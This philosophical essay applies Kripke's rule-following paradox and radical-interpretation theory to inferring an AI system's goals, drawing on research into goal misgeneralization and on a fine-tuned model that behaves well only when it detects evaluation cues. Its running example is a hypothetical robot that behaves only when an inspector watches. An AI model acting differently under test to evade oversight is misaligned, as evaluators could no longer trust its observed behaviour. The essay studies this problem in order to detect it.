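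But the players who formed the wedge understood what a touchdown was and had found a new way to score one. Badea and Artus use "interpretation" both when a goal leaves open how to achieve it and when the words for a goal leave open what would count as achieving it. Suppose we tell the robot to get parcels to doors as fast as possible and it starts hurling them from the street. It has the goal we gave it, but we asked for the wrong thing, and one morning of testing would reveal what it does. A robot that took "door" to mean "quoor" would have a different goal from the one we intended, and we might not notice until it had to deliver a heavy parcel.

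The interpretation problem therefore mostly concerns how to specify a goal, while Arvan's concerns how to find out which goal a system has learned. Badea and Artus do not consider their problem hopeless. They hold that its risk grows in proportion to a machine's causal connections to the world, a claim they call the Law of Interpretative Exposure. A program that only plays Go can surprise its opponents without harming anyone, but the same inventiveness could be dangerous in a program that negotiates business deals or plans medical treatment. Limiting what a machine can affect is one way to reduce the risk without needing a perfectly worded rule.

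### Systems that behave differently when tested

Testers don't usually need to identify the exact function a system has learned. Suppose an inspector checks 3,000 of the robot's deliveries, chosen at random, and all of them succeed. If the robot failed once in every thousand deliveries, the chance of 3,000 successes would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The inspector has good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, even though infinitely many policies fit the results.

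This reasoning works only if future deliveries are like the ones the inspector sampled and the robot behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens when a system violates the second condition. Suppose the inspector always arrives in an orange van, and the robot delivers parcels when it can see the van and throws them in the canal when it can't. Checking 3,000 more deliveries won't reveal this, because the robot will see the van during all of them.

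In Santos-Grueiro's statement of the problem, each hypothesis θ about what a system is like determines a probability distribution P_θ over the possible results of a given set of tests. If P_θ = P_θ′ for two different hypotheses, no analysis of the results can favour either one. He calls this "normative indistinguishability" when the hypotheses are about alignment. The tests verify a hypothesis, in his sense, only if no other hypothesis gives the same distribution.

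A system is "evaluation-aware", in his terms, if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about whether it is being tested. Any correlation with testing is enough, even if the signal is less reliable than an orange van. His theorem is that if systems can be evaluation-aware, good behaviour on a finite set of tests shows only that a system belongs to a class of systems that behave well on those tests. Some members of the class may behave very differently elsewhere.

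Santos-Grueiro calls hypotheses in the same class "behaviourally equivalent", but they are equivalent only relative to the tests. A further test could tell them apart, for example if the inspector came in an unmarked car. A tester can reach the date in the canal goal by waiting, but an ordinary working day is much harder to include in a test if the system can recognise tests. Santos-Grueiro concludes that in general testers would need information beyond a system's inputs and outputs. He says behavioural tests are still useful for finding violations and measuring how well a system behaves under the tested conditions.

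A system can depend on such a signal without intending to deceive. It may have picked up an accidental regularity in the tests. Our robot, for example, might simply have learned to follow orange vans, which happen to park near doors. Or the system may be using the signal to pursue different objectives in different contexts. Santos-Grueiro notes that the two cases look the same in the tests.

### Rivals that turned out to be real

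The best-known real example of an untested rival arose from an accidental regularity in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level from left to right. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was at the far right end of every training level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end of the level" therefore fitted its training equally well.

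The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. If it had fallen into pits or stopped moving, we could have said it wanted the coin and was bad at getting it in unfamiliar levels. Its competence makes "get to the end" a much better description of its goal. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the agent ignored it far less often.

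People could have foreseen this without an infinite list of possible goals. The coin had always been at the end of the level in training, so there was a specific reason to ask which of the two the agent was pursuing, and moving the coin answered that question. "Get to the end" and "keep going right" may both still fit the agent's behavior, but further levels could distinguish them.

In 2026, Santos-Grueiro produced a rival of this sort in a language model. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that already followed instructions, so that its behaviour depended on whether a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. It complied perfectly when those signs were present, but its behaviour diverged when a prompt conveyed the same intention to evaluate only implicitly. He used ordinary supervised learning and no harmful material. The result shows that such systems are possible and fairly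 easy to make. Because he built the model to behave this way, it doesn't show how often they arise by accident, and in that respect the coin agent is more worrying.

### Testing language models on addition

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, turned Kripke's example into an experiment. They fine-tuned language models on 50,000 sums of numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers. The maximum length in training corresponds to 57 in Kripke's example.

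The models varied in how well they learned, but their accuracy fell steeply just past the boundary. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67 | 15.85 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
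| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60 | 13.60 | 2.29 |

A tester who gave Lucie-7B only sums of up to 30 digits might easily have concluded that it had learned to add. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B explicit information about which digits belonged in the same column, it got 34.2% of the longest sums right instead of none, although this information did not include how to carry.

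They ran a similar test on "all", or universal quantification. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct lists of numbers and asked whether every number was positive. In one version, they also told it to assume the answer was yes, read from left to right, and switch to no on reaching a counterexample. These instructions improved its accuracy on short and medium lists, but its accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. The researchers also trained small models from scratch on lists of up to 40 numbers and tested them on lists of up to 100. Models that learned to write out each intermediate step could handle longer lists than models that learned only the answers, but they also failed once the lists got long enough.

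We can't infer from these results what the strongest current systems can do, because the models are small or fairly old, and in the prompting experiments with Qwen3 models the researchers switched off the extended reasoning that those models can do before answering. None of the models turned out to be following quaddition. People also often make mistakes when adding 35-digit numbers, and we don't infer that they mean something else by "plus". Barman and colleagues would expect accuracy to decline gradually if such mistakes were the only problem, and they take the sudden collapse as a sign that the models never acquired the rule. This inference is plausible but not certain, because, as they acknowledge, handling longer numerals is a separate difficulty from knowing how to add.

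Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of new cases does not by itself establish that a model has learned a general rule. They recommend testing whether the model can form a general rule and apply it to new values. In one such test, a model had to turn a word problem about selling eggs into a formula and then apply that formula to a matching problem about ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second kind of problem directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas.

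These tests are finite too, so a perfect score on all of them would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic. But they can still distinguish between hypotheses that an ordinary test of answers cannot separate, which is all any scientific test can do. They also show that asking a model for its working has limits. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a step-by-step procedure for addition and told it to record each step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those. For 55,900 + 40,560, its recorded steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

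## Do facts about what a system would do settle its goal?

A test can only record what a system did. But a glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Philosophers call this a disposition, a fact about what something would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. In Kripke's story you had never added 68 and 57, but it may have been true last week that you would have answered 125 if asked. Perhaps that disposition is the fact the sceptic could not find.

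Dispositionalism is the theory that facts about what people would do determine what they mean. In the simplest version, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to reply with the sum whenever asked for x + y. Similarly, to have goal G is to be disposed to bring G about. On this view, if the delivery robot would take a 25-kilogram parcel to the door, its goal is to deliver and not to queliver, even if nobody ever posts such a parcel.

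Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, separates a bold version of this theory from a modest one. The bold version is that meaning addition *is* a disposition. He objects that you are disposed to say 125 partly because you mean addition, and nothing can explain itself. The same objection applies to the robot if its goal explains why it would look for a detour. The modest version is that dispositions fix meanings, so two people with exactly the same dispositions could not mean different things. The objection doesn't affect this version, which would be enough for an engineer who wants to infer goals from dispositions.

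Kripke's objection that dispositions are not normative does not apply to goals, because a goal need not justify anything. His other two main objections are that our dispositions cover only finitely many cases and that we are disposed to make mistakes.

### Numbers too large to add

Some numbers are so long that if someone asked you to add them, you would, as Kripke put it, "die of old age before the questioner completes his question". You are therefore not disposed to give their sum, or any other answer. So your dispositions fit both addition and a version of quaddition that differs from addition only for numbers you could never take in.

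Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that even a glass has dispositions that cover infinitely many cases. It would break if you struck it at this angle or that one, here or on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Blackburn thought a person can likewise be disposed to give a particular answer to an enormous sum, namely the one she would reach by repeating her usual procedures often enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, and the sceptic is asking which rule she follows.

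In 1989 Boghossian thought that Kripke had not made his case. We don't know everything that would be true if gases were ideal, but we still know how the volume of an ideal gas would vary with pressure. Perhaps we can also know how someone with an ideal memory and lifespan would answer addition problems. Boghossian admitted that some idealisations are illegitimate, since a tortoise can't outrun a hare merely because it would if it were much bigger and faster. But he thought Kripke had to show that the idealisation needed for addition was one of these.

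By 2015 Boghossian had come to agree with Kripke on this point. We can imagine the glass breaking on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine a person adding numbers of any length we have to give her a different brain. With a brain the size of the universe she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion. Kripke had added that we have no idea what a person with an enlarged brain would say, since she might go mad or start to quadd. If we stipulate that she would carry out her original intentions, we assume that there is a fact about what she intended, which the sceptic denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the conclusion is that she has no dispositions for such numbers, rather than dispositions we don't know.

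An object can have a disposition that something always stops from showing. A fragile glass would stay fragile if a sorcerer stood by, ready to make it unbreakable the moment it fell. But this doesn't show that a person has a disposition to add numbers too large for her to handle, because her limits are part of her, while the sorcerer, as Boghossian points out, is separate from the glass.

Jared Warren (2020) tries to solve the problem without appealing to what people would do if they had bigger brains. Guardo explains the proposal in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*. You add long numbers column by column. If the numbers are long enough, you will die before you finish, but for each column you are disposed to add the two digits and write down the result. Warren counts these linked dispositions as a "composite" disposition to give the sum. Guardo finds this promising. However,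 you have no disposition to read off the finished row of a sum that you could never finish, so the sceptic can still ask why the right answer is that row and not 5.

### Copying a model and asking it

Much of this difficulty disappears with a language model. Its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, normally stay the same while people use it. The weights and the software that runs the model together determine how probable each output is for every input the model can take. Engineers can also put each question to a fresh copy of the model, so that no question influences the answer to another.

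The blog post *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025) imagines that a mad scientist who once scanned Alice atom by atom builds a duplicate of her past self and asks it for 68 + 57. The duplicate says 125. The post argues that this doesn't answer the sceptic, because it reveals what Alice would have said and not what she should have said. With people, the method is only a thought experiment, but engineers can use it to find out a model's goal, since a goal doesn't require that kind of "should".

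The number of possible inputs is huge but finite. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and room for 1,000 of them, there are about 10^5,000 different inputs of full length. Nobody could try them all, but there is a fact about what the model would do with each. The model's dispositions therefore cover every input that fits, unlike a person's, which are limited by fatigue and death.

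Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument to challenge the idea that a model can get meanings from past uses of words alone. Past uses leave the meaning open, but a trained model also has dispositions for sums that were not in its training data. Their own models had such dispositions, and mostly gave wrong answers to the longer sums. Those wrong answers raise Kripke's question of whether the models were making mistakes or computing something else, rather than his separate problem of dispositions running out.

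For inputs too long for a model to take in, the philosophers' replies work only slightly better than they did for people. Engineers can often give a model room for longer inputs, so the extension Blackburn imagined can sometimes be carried out. But there may be several ways to do it, and the enlarged models may behave differently from each other. Boghossian would say that each is a changed system, whose behaviour doesn't show what the original was disposed to do. Warren's composite dispositions suit a program that adds column by column, but the mechanism behind the steps is presumably what justifies joining them in one way rather than another.

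### Goals about the distant future

Goals can also concern times that a system will never reach. We could test now whether the robot would switch to the canal after 2030 by setting a copy's clock to 2031 and handing it a parcel, assuming it can't tell that the clock is wrong. But if the clock has only four digits for the year, we can't use this method to test for a goal that changes in the year 10,000.

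What a robot does today may reveal some of its goals for the distant future, if it plans ahead. Suppose it can give up a month of deliveries to build a bridge that will speed up deliveries for the next century. It will build the bridge if its goal gives equal weight to all future deliveries, but not if the goal covers only this year's. We can offer it the same choice with bridges that last a thousand or ten thousand years, so the fact that a goal concerns a time after the robot is gone doesn't by itself prevent us from testing for it.

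A system's inputs can present only finitely many choices, but there are infinitely many future dates. So we can always construct two goals that differ only at a date too remote to affect any choice the system could face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!". Because Glenn is finite and time is infinite, the sceptic can always propose that after some sufficiently late date the sentence will accompany a plan to write a novel.

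This indeterminacy is less troubling for goals than for arithmetic. We believe that every sum has one right answer, so we find it hard to accept that nothing settles what "plus" means for very long numbers. We can more easily accept that nothing settles whether the robot wants parcels at doors in a year it cannot represent. The indeterminacy would matter if the robot were designing a successor with a better clock, because the robot's dispositions would not determine which successor shared its goal. Even then, engineers could test the successor.

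### When is a disposition a mistake?

Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. On the simple theory, she means by "+" whatever function her answers fit. They fit addition without carrying, so she hasn't made a mistake. Boghossian gives an example of the same problem with words, in which a man calls some cows "horse" because they look like horses on a dark night. If the word means whatever he is disposed to apply it to, then for him "horse" means "horse or cow". The robot whose parcels end up in the canal when it skids on ice raises the same problem for goals.

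The natural repair is to count only what people would do in good conditions. Kripke answers that someone may forget to carry even when she is well rested and in pleasant surroundings. Boghossian adds that a person's other beliefs can cause mistakes however good the conditions are. A man may call a currawong a magpie because he thinks magpies look like that, or because the Pope, whom he trusts, has said it is one. To exclude every such mistake, we would have to list the beliefs he must not have. But we would then need to know what makes something a belief about magpies, which is the kind of fact the theory was supposed to explain.

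Warren's account is more careful. On his view, you mean addition if your disposition to give sums meets three conditions:

- It holds in *normal* situations, in which nothing inside or outside you interferes with your general cognitive functioning.
- It is *general*: you give the sum in the overwhelming majority of those situations.
- It is *stable*: as you check your answer again and again, the share of other answers tends towards zero.

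So a drunken answer of 28 is a mistake, because you would have said 38 if sober. Warren accepts that a few mistakes may still happen in normal situations.

Critics say that defining "normal" assumes the meaning to be explained. Suppose Jones gives sums in all normal situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she may mean addition and be answering correctly, or she may mean some other function and be answering incorrectly. To rule out the second possibility, it seems we would have to define normal situations as ones in which she means addition.

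In *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, Berg (2025) asks what counts as interference. People answer differently with and without oxygen, but we don't say that oxygen interferes with their thinking. Warren can reply that human cognition evolved in air, so we can use that history to identify normal conditions without mentioning meanings. For an AI system, the corresponding history is presumably its training.

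This gives the right result for the robot on ice if it learned its job in summer. But the robot in the earlier example delivers parcels only when it can see the inspector's orange van. If the van followed it throughout its training, then normal conditions include the van, and the robot's goal is to deliver parcels. Throwing parcels in the canal on an ordinary working day would then always be a mistake, like skidding, which is the conclusion safety researchers would most want to avoid.

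We can't decide which dispositions matter just by asking whether anyone was watching. *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* describes Johnson, who understands addition but always forgets to carry unless an instructor is there to correct him. We naturally take his supervised answers as the guide to what he means. The robot also behaves differently when supervised, but its supervised behaviour is misleading.

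Berg also finds a gap in the third condition. If you always reply with the sum, the sceptic can say that you mean to add except on prime-numbered attempts, when you mean to quadd. On his account, your answers are wrong on attempts 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. But primes make up 25% of the first hundred numbers and under 8% of the first million, and their share tends towards zero, so the sceptic's function passes the stability test as well as addition does. We could insist on the function that makes your answers wrong least often, but then the woman who never carries would be right every time, which is the problem we started with.

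Guardo thinks the deeper difficulty is explaining why some dispositions count and others don't. You have some dispositions for when you are sober and others for when you are drunk. Even if the sober ones match addition perfectly, we need to explain why they, rather than the drunk ones, make it true that you mean addition. Neuroscientists who identify stored knowledge with certain facts about the cortex can point to patients with damage there and begin to explain how the storage works. Guardo thinks dispositionalists have nothing comparable to offer.

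### A program that loses at chess

Imagine a chess program that loses 98 games out of 100 against a good club player. Nothing is interfering with it, and it repeats its blunders when we set up the same positions again. Most people would say that it is trying to win and is bad at chess. But it has a general and stable disposition, in normal conditions, to lose to good players. If we apply Warren's conditions to goals instead of meanings, they allow us to conclude that it aims to lose.

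Other dispositions support the ordinary view. A program skilled at losing would give away its queen and expose its king against a good player, and so lose quickly. Ours does not lose so easily. If it also wins almost every game against an opponent that moves at random, we have good reason to doubt that it wants to lose, because a skilled loser would avoid giving checkmate.

We can also set up a hundred positions in which exactly one of thirty legal moves gives checkmate. A program that chose at random would play that move about three times, and one skilled at losing would never play it. Suppose ours plays it ninety times. Suppose also that it wins more games when we let it look four moves ahead instead of two. If it aimed to lose, looking further ahead should make it lose more often.

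So the program is bad at winning, rather than good at losing, because of how its results change. It does better at winning when winning gets easier or it has more computing power, and worse at losing when losing gets easier. If its results didn't vary with difficulty, they would give us no reason to attribute either goal to it.

"Easier" need not presuppose the goal, in the way "normal" was said to presuppose the meaning, because we can apply the test to both goals. A position with an immediate checkmate is easy if the goal is to win, and one where the program can throw away its queen is easy if the goal is to lose. We can list the easy positions for each goal before deciding which goal the program has. The program does well on the list for winning and badly on the list for losing.

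This also partly answers Guardo. We have reason to care about these patterns because they let us predict what the program will do against new opponents and with more computing power. Attributing a goal is useful for the same purpose. Guardo could still ask why having a goal should consist in being predictable in this way.

The same method helps with the robot. Suppose the town builds a fence along the canal. If the robot has only been skidding on ice, its parcels will now end up against the fence. If it throws parcels in the canal whenever the inspector is away, it may look for a gap or take them to a bridge. If the robot finds another way to get parcels into the canal, that is good evidence that they weren't landing there by accident, whatever the conditions were during training.

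### The rivals that dispositions leave

A system's dispositions rule out rival accounts of its goal even when no one has tested those accounts. Before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, it was already true that their agent would often run past the coin if it were moved. It is also already true that the robot would throw parcels in the canal if the van were absent, even if no inspector ever finds a way to check. Such facts exist even when they are very hard to discover.

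Two goals can differ only in what they require for addresses the robot cannot read or dates it cannot represent. In that case, the robot's dispositions within those limits give no reason to attribute one goal rather than the other.

Facts about what a system would do also fail to rule out other goals that fit the same behaviour. The sceptic can say that the chess program wants to lose but always mistakenly picks the move that is worst for that goal. Such a program takes every free queen and gives checkmate whenever it can. More computing power makes it win more often, because it gets better at identifying the move least likely to lose. Further experiments can't show whether the program wants to win or lose, since its policy is the same on both accounts.

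The sceptic's account is absurd, even though it gets every disposition right. We reject it because we expect agents to choose sensible means to their ends, or because we doubt that the program's workings contain anything like a wish to lose. Some rival accounts that fit the dispositions equally well are less far-fetched. The robot that wants to annoy householders believes that only a parcel at the door annoys them, so delivering parcels is a sensible means to its end.

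## Why can complete knowledge of behaviour leave beliefs and desires open?

Two beings with different desires can behave the same way if their beliefs also differ, as with the robot that wants to annoy householders. Philosophers encountered this problem when thinking about radical interpretation, the task of working out a being's beliefs, desires and meanings without knowing any of them in advance.

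The American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "attached part of a rabbit" fits the occasion equally well, since whenever a rabbit is in view, some of its parts are too. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the word for "same", and either translation of "gavagai" can fit the speaker's answer if the word for "same" is translated to suit it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the upshot is that there is never one uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Quine thought the problem also arises within our own language, and *A New Approach to Charity* quotes his remark that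 it "at home differs none from radical translation".

Davidson's interpreter tries to work out both what a speaker believes and what her words mean from her behaviour alone. The basic evidence is which sentences she accepts as true, but that depends on both what the sentences mean and what she believes. If she says "ambulance" as a white van goes by, she may have mistaken the van for an ambulance, or she may use the word for any white van.

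Davidson later added desires to his account of interpretation. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain, his interpreter offers the speaker pairs of sentences and observes which one she would rather have true. From the pattern of her choices, the interpreter identifies a word that means "not both", uses it to define "and", "or" and the other logical connectives, and works out how strongly she believes each sentence. The interpreter assigns meanings to her other words only after these steps. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it puzzling how anyone could tell whether she picks a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she thinks it already is.

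Lewis gave Karl's interpreter every physical fact about Karl, including what he would do in circumstances that never arise. Lewis thought Davidson gave too much weight to language and too little to what people do when they aren't speaking. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then the meanings of Karl's words. The delivery robot doesn't speak, so this is the only possible order for interpreting it.

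On Lewis's account, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have had at least as much expected utility as anything else he could have done. The interpreter has to start from bare movements, such as the physical fact that Karl's fingers moved along a certain path, because whether he signed a cheque already depends on what he intended.

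### Two unknowns in one choice

Suppose the robot can reach a house in 10 minutes over a bridge, but will need 40 minutes if it finds the bridge closed. A longer road always takes 20 minutes, and the robot chooses the longer road. If it wants to minimise its average journey time, it must think the bridge has more than a one in three chance of being closed. If it only wants to arrive within half an hour, it would choose the longer road even if it thought the bridge was almost certainly open. We could infer its credence from its goal, or something about its goal from its credence, but we know neither.

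Observing more of the robot's choices helps to show what it wants. Suppose the robot gives the bridge an even chance of being closed, and roadworks lengthen the other road to 29 minutes. If it wants to minimise its average travel time, it will now take the bridge, which averages 25 minutes. If it wants to arrive within half an hour, it will still take the longer road. One might therefore hope that enough choices would settle both its beliefs and its desires.

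Lewis argued that a person's choices and evidence, even together, never settle what that person believes and desires. Many philosophers think choices alone can settle this, because of theorems by Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Leonard Savage in 1954. The theorems give conditions on a person's preferences under which exactly one set of credences, and one set of utilities apart from the choice of unit and zero, makes those preferences maximise expected utility. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, holds that Lewis was right and that the theorems, although correct, give us no reason to think otherwise.

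### Swapping worlds

The philosopher Robbie Williams describes the general pattern of such arguments in an interview, *The Nature of Representation* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2015). We assume that a person's beliefs and desires are whatever would make the person's actions rational given the evidence, and then show that crazy interpretations meet this condition as well as sensible ones do.

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, fits his proof into one dense paragraph. It concerns possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, including everything the subject never finds out about. An interpretation consists of two functions:

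- C gives each world a credence. Credences are never negative and add up to 1.
- V gives each world a value, a number for how desirable the subject finds it.

When the subject receives evidence E, the worlds that conflict with E drop out, and the credences of the others grow in proportion until they add up to 1 again. V stays the same. The subject then judges each possible action b by the average value of the remaining worlds in which it does b, weighted by their credences:

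value of b after E = [sum of C(w) × V(w)] ÷ [sum of C(w)],

where both sums run over the worlds w in which E is true and the subject does b. The interpretation *fits* if, whatever evidence the subject received, it would do something with at least as high a value as any alternative. Fit therefore covers everything the subject would do as well as everything it has done.

Two worlds are *equivalent* if the subject has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. No evidence can exclude one of them and leave the other, and the subject can't do b in one without doing b in the other. So any sum that includes one world includes the other. Fit therefore depends only on the total credence of each class of equivalent worlds and the average value of the worlds in it, weighted by credence. Reassigning the pairs of C and V values among the worlds in a class doesn't change fit.

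Suppose the robot can either leave its last parcel at the door or take it back to the depot. There may be a vandal about, who waits until the robot has gone and then throws the parcel in the canal. The robot will never see the parcel again, and nobody will ever tell it what happened. (Lewis's model also gives the robot credences about its own choice, which may look odd but does no harm here.)

| World | Sensible C | Sensible V | Perverse C | Perverse V |
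|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it, no vandal: the householder gets it | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | −20 |
| Leaves it, vandal: it ends up in the canal | 0.1 | −20 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Takes it back, no vandal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Takes it back, vandal | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The perverse interpretation swaps the first world's credence and value with the second world's. On both interpretations, the worlds in which the robot leaves the parcel have a total credence of 0.7 and a weighted sum of (0.6 × 10) + (0.1 × −20) = 4. Leaving the parcel therefore has a value of 4 ÷ 0.7, or about 5.7, and taking it back has a value of 0, so the robot leaves it at the door on both interpretations.

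On the perverse interpretation, though, the robot wants the parcel in the canal. It thinks there is probably a vandal about, and leaves the parcel at the door hoping the vandal will throw it in. It doesn't throw the parcel in itself because it is fairly sure that a passer-by would later fish it out and give it to the householder. We get this belief by exchanging two more worlds. The sensible robot is fairly sure that a parcel it threw in the canal would stay there, and allows a small chance that a passer-by would rescue it.

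Giving the robot more evidence doesn't help us tell which beliefs and desires it has. Suppose we show it live pictures of a vandal picking up the parcel. The sensible robot has a credence of 0.9 that the pictures are genuine and 0.1 that they are fake and the parcel is safe indoors. The perverse robot has these credences exchanged, so it is 90% sure that the pictures are fake and the parcel is safe, which is not what it wants. If the sensible robot would rush back to save the parcel, the perverse one would too, because it believes that rushing back is the way to get the parcel into the canal. The perverse robot wants the same thing throughout, and believes that what it sees is a bad guide to what happens to parcels.

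Lewis points out that any ordinary world is equivalent to some where everything the subject never observes is horribly nasty, and to others where the patterns the subject has observed break down everywhere else. By swapping equivalent worlds, we can interpret anyone as hoping for the nasty ones or expecting the irregular ones. He admits that his model omits intentions, changes in basic values and limits on people's logical ability, among other things, but he conjectures that perverse interpretations would still fit if we added them.

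We also can't exclude these interpretations by looking at other subjects of the same kind. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had stated Karl's problem too individualistically. On the corrected view, as Elliott explains it, a state of Karl's brain is a certain belief because of how states of that type typically behave, even if Karl's is an exception. But if every robot of the same model behaves as ours does, we can make the same exchange for all of them.

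The proof has a gap. Its formula comes from evidential decision theory, which values an action by how good the news that you had done it would be. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, notes that Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which values an action by what it would bring about. Elliott doubts that the difference matters much. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, takes it more seriously, because Lewis's sketch of the argument fails under his own theory of rational choice.

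The robot's choice has no influence on whether a vandal is about, so on the causal theory it should use its overall credence that a vandal is about when it considers leaving the parcel. On the sensible interpretation, that credence is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and leaving the parcel is worth (0.85 × 10) + (0.15 × −20) = 5.5. On the perverse interpretation, it is 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65, and leaving the parcel is worth (0.35 × −20) + (0.65 × 10) = −0.5. The perverse robot would take the parcel back to the depot, so the perverse interpretation no longer fits the robot's behaviour.

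We can repair it by also swapping the credences of the two worlds in which the robot takes the parcel back. The robot's overall credence in a vandal is then 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, and leaving the parcel is again worth 5.5. Williams similarly generalises the argument so that it still works under a different decision theory.

### Living in a bubble

Williams focuses mainly on interpretations on which the world is normal only near the subject. In his example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. He hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in an ordinary world. But he would also hit the seesaw if he were convinced that things behave in the usual way only inside a bubble a few hundred miles across, and wanted to be rich in a world like that but didn't care whether he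 was rich in an ordinary one.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe these "bubble interpretations" as ones on which the subject gives very little credence to events beyond its immediate surroundings and is indifferent to them. Lewis's formula makes one easy to construct. For each class of equivalent worlds, we pick a world that contains only what the subject needs to have the same evidence and behave in the same way. We assign this world the class's total credence and average value. On this interpretation, the robot has a credence of 0.7 in a world where it leaves the parcel and the street ceases to exist as soon as the robot turns the corner, and it values that world at about 5.7.

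This robot values a world only according to what it senses and does there, so it doesn't care whether anyone opens a parcel. It will still shelter parcels from the rain if the sensible robot would, because the recipe gives a high value to the world in which it does so. As with the trivial reward function, we can exclude such a goal by considering only goals about where parcels end up, but the robot's behaviour doesn't require this restriction.

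### Preferences fix only a product

Jeffrey's decision theory, on which both Lewis and Davidson relied, also leaves beliefs open, in a way that doesn't require vandals or vanishing streets. The theory gives every proposition a utility according to how welcome the news of it would be. A tautology such as "the parcel will arrive or it won't" is no news, so its utility is 0. Preferences determine only the product of a proposition's credence and its utility, a limitation that Jeffrey knew about and on which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson build their case.

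Suppose that credences P and utilities u represent an agent's preferences. Choose any number c for which 1 + cu is positive for every outcome, and set

P′ = P(1 + cu) and u′ = u / (1 + cu).

Multiplying the two gives P′u′ = Pu, so every product stays the same. The new credences also add up to 1, because their sum is the sum of the old credences, which is 1, plus c times the sum of the products Pu. The sum of those products is the utility of the tautology, which is 0.

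Here is an example with c = 0.5, for a parcel that the robot has left at a door.

| What happens to the parcel | P | u | P′ | u′ | Product in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The householder finds it today | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| The householder finds it next week | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.35 | −0.29 | −0.1 |
| Somebody steals it | 0.3 | −0.67 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

On the old credences, the robot thinks the householder is more likely to find the parcel next week than today, and on the new ones it thinks the reverse. Yet its preferences among the three outcomes and all their combinations are the same, because u′ is higher whenever u is higher. For example, "today or next week" has a utility of 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29, on the old numbers and 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 on the new ones, so it falls between "today" and the tautology in both cases. New evidence doesn't separate the two interpretations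 either. After learning E, the robot compares propositions such as "E is true and I go back" and "E is true and I drive on", whose order was already the same under both interpretations.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla, who wants a successful career. They compare the proposition that she will have one and it will snow in London in December with the proposition that she will have one and it will snow in Copenhagen in December. Karla may well believe the second more strongly, but you can't tell this from her preferences.

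Davidson compared the indeterminacy of interpretation to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. But switching temperature scales never changes which of two days was hotter, whereas switching from P to P′ reverses which of two outcomes the robot thinks more likely. Such a reversal also matters for Davidson's method. Suppose Karla holds a sentence true if her credence in it is above 0.5. If one representation gives two sentences credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and another reverses them, the interpreter can't tell which sentence she holds true, and so has no definite evidence for the later stage of assigning meanings.

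For goals, the result is less worrying. Both interpretations rank the robot's three outcomes in the same order, and only the distances between them change. On the old utilities, the gap between "today" and "next week" is three times the gap between "next week" and theft, and on the new ones it is about 1.3 times. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot is hoping for theft can ignore this difference. Exchanging worlds, by contrast, produced an interpretation on which the robot wants parcels in the canal.

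A single further fact could also remove this indeterminacy. If we knew that the robot's credence in "today" was 0.3, then c would have to be 0, and all its other credences and utilities would follow. One such fact would not rule out Lewis's perverse interpretations. Williams observes that even knowing how likely the subject considers various things it might perceive would not rule out any bubble interpretation, since they all agree on those probabilities.

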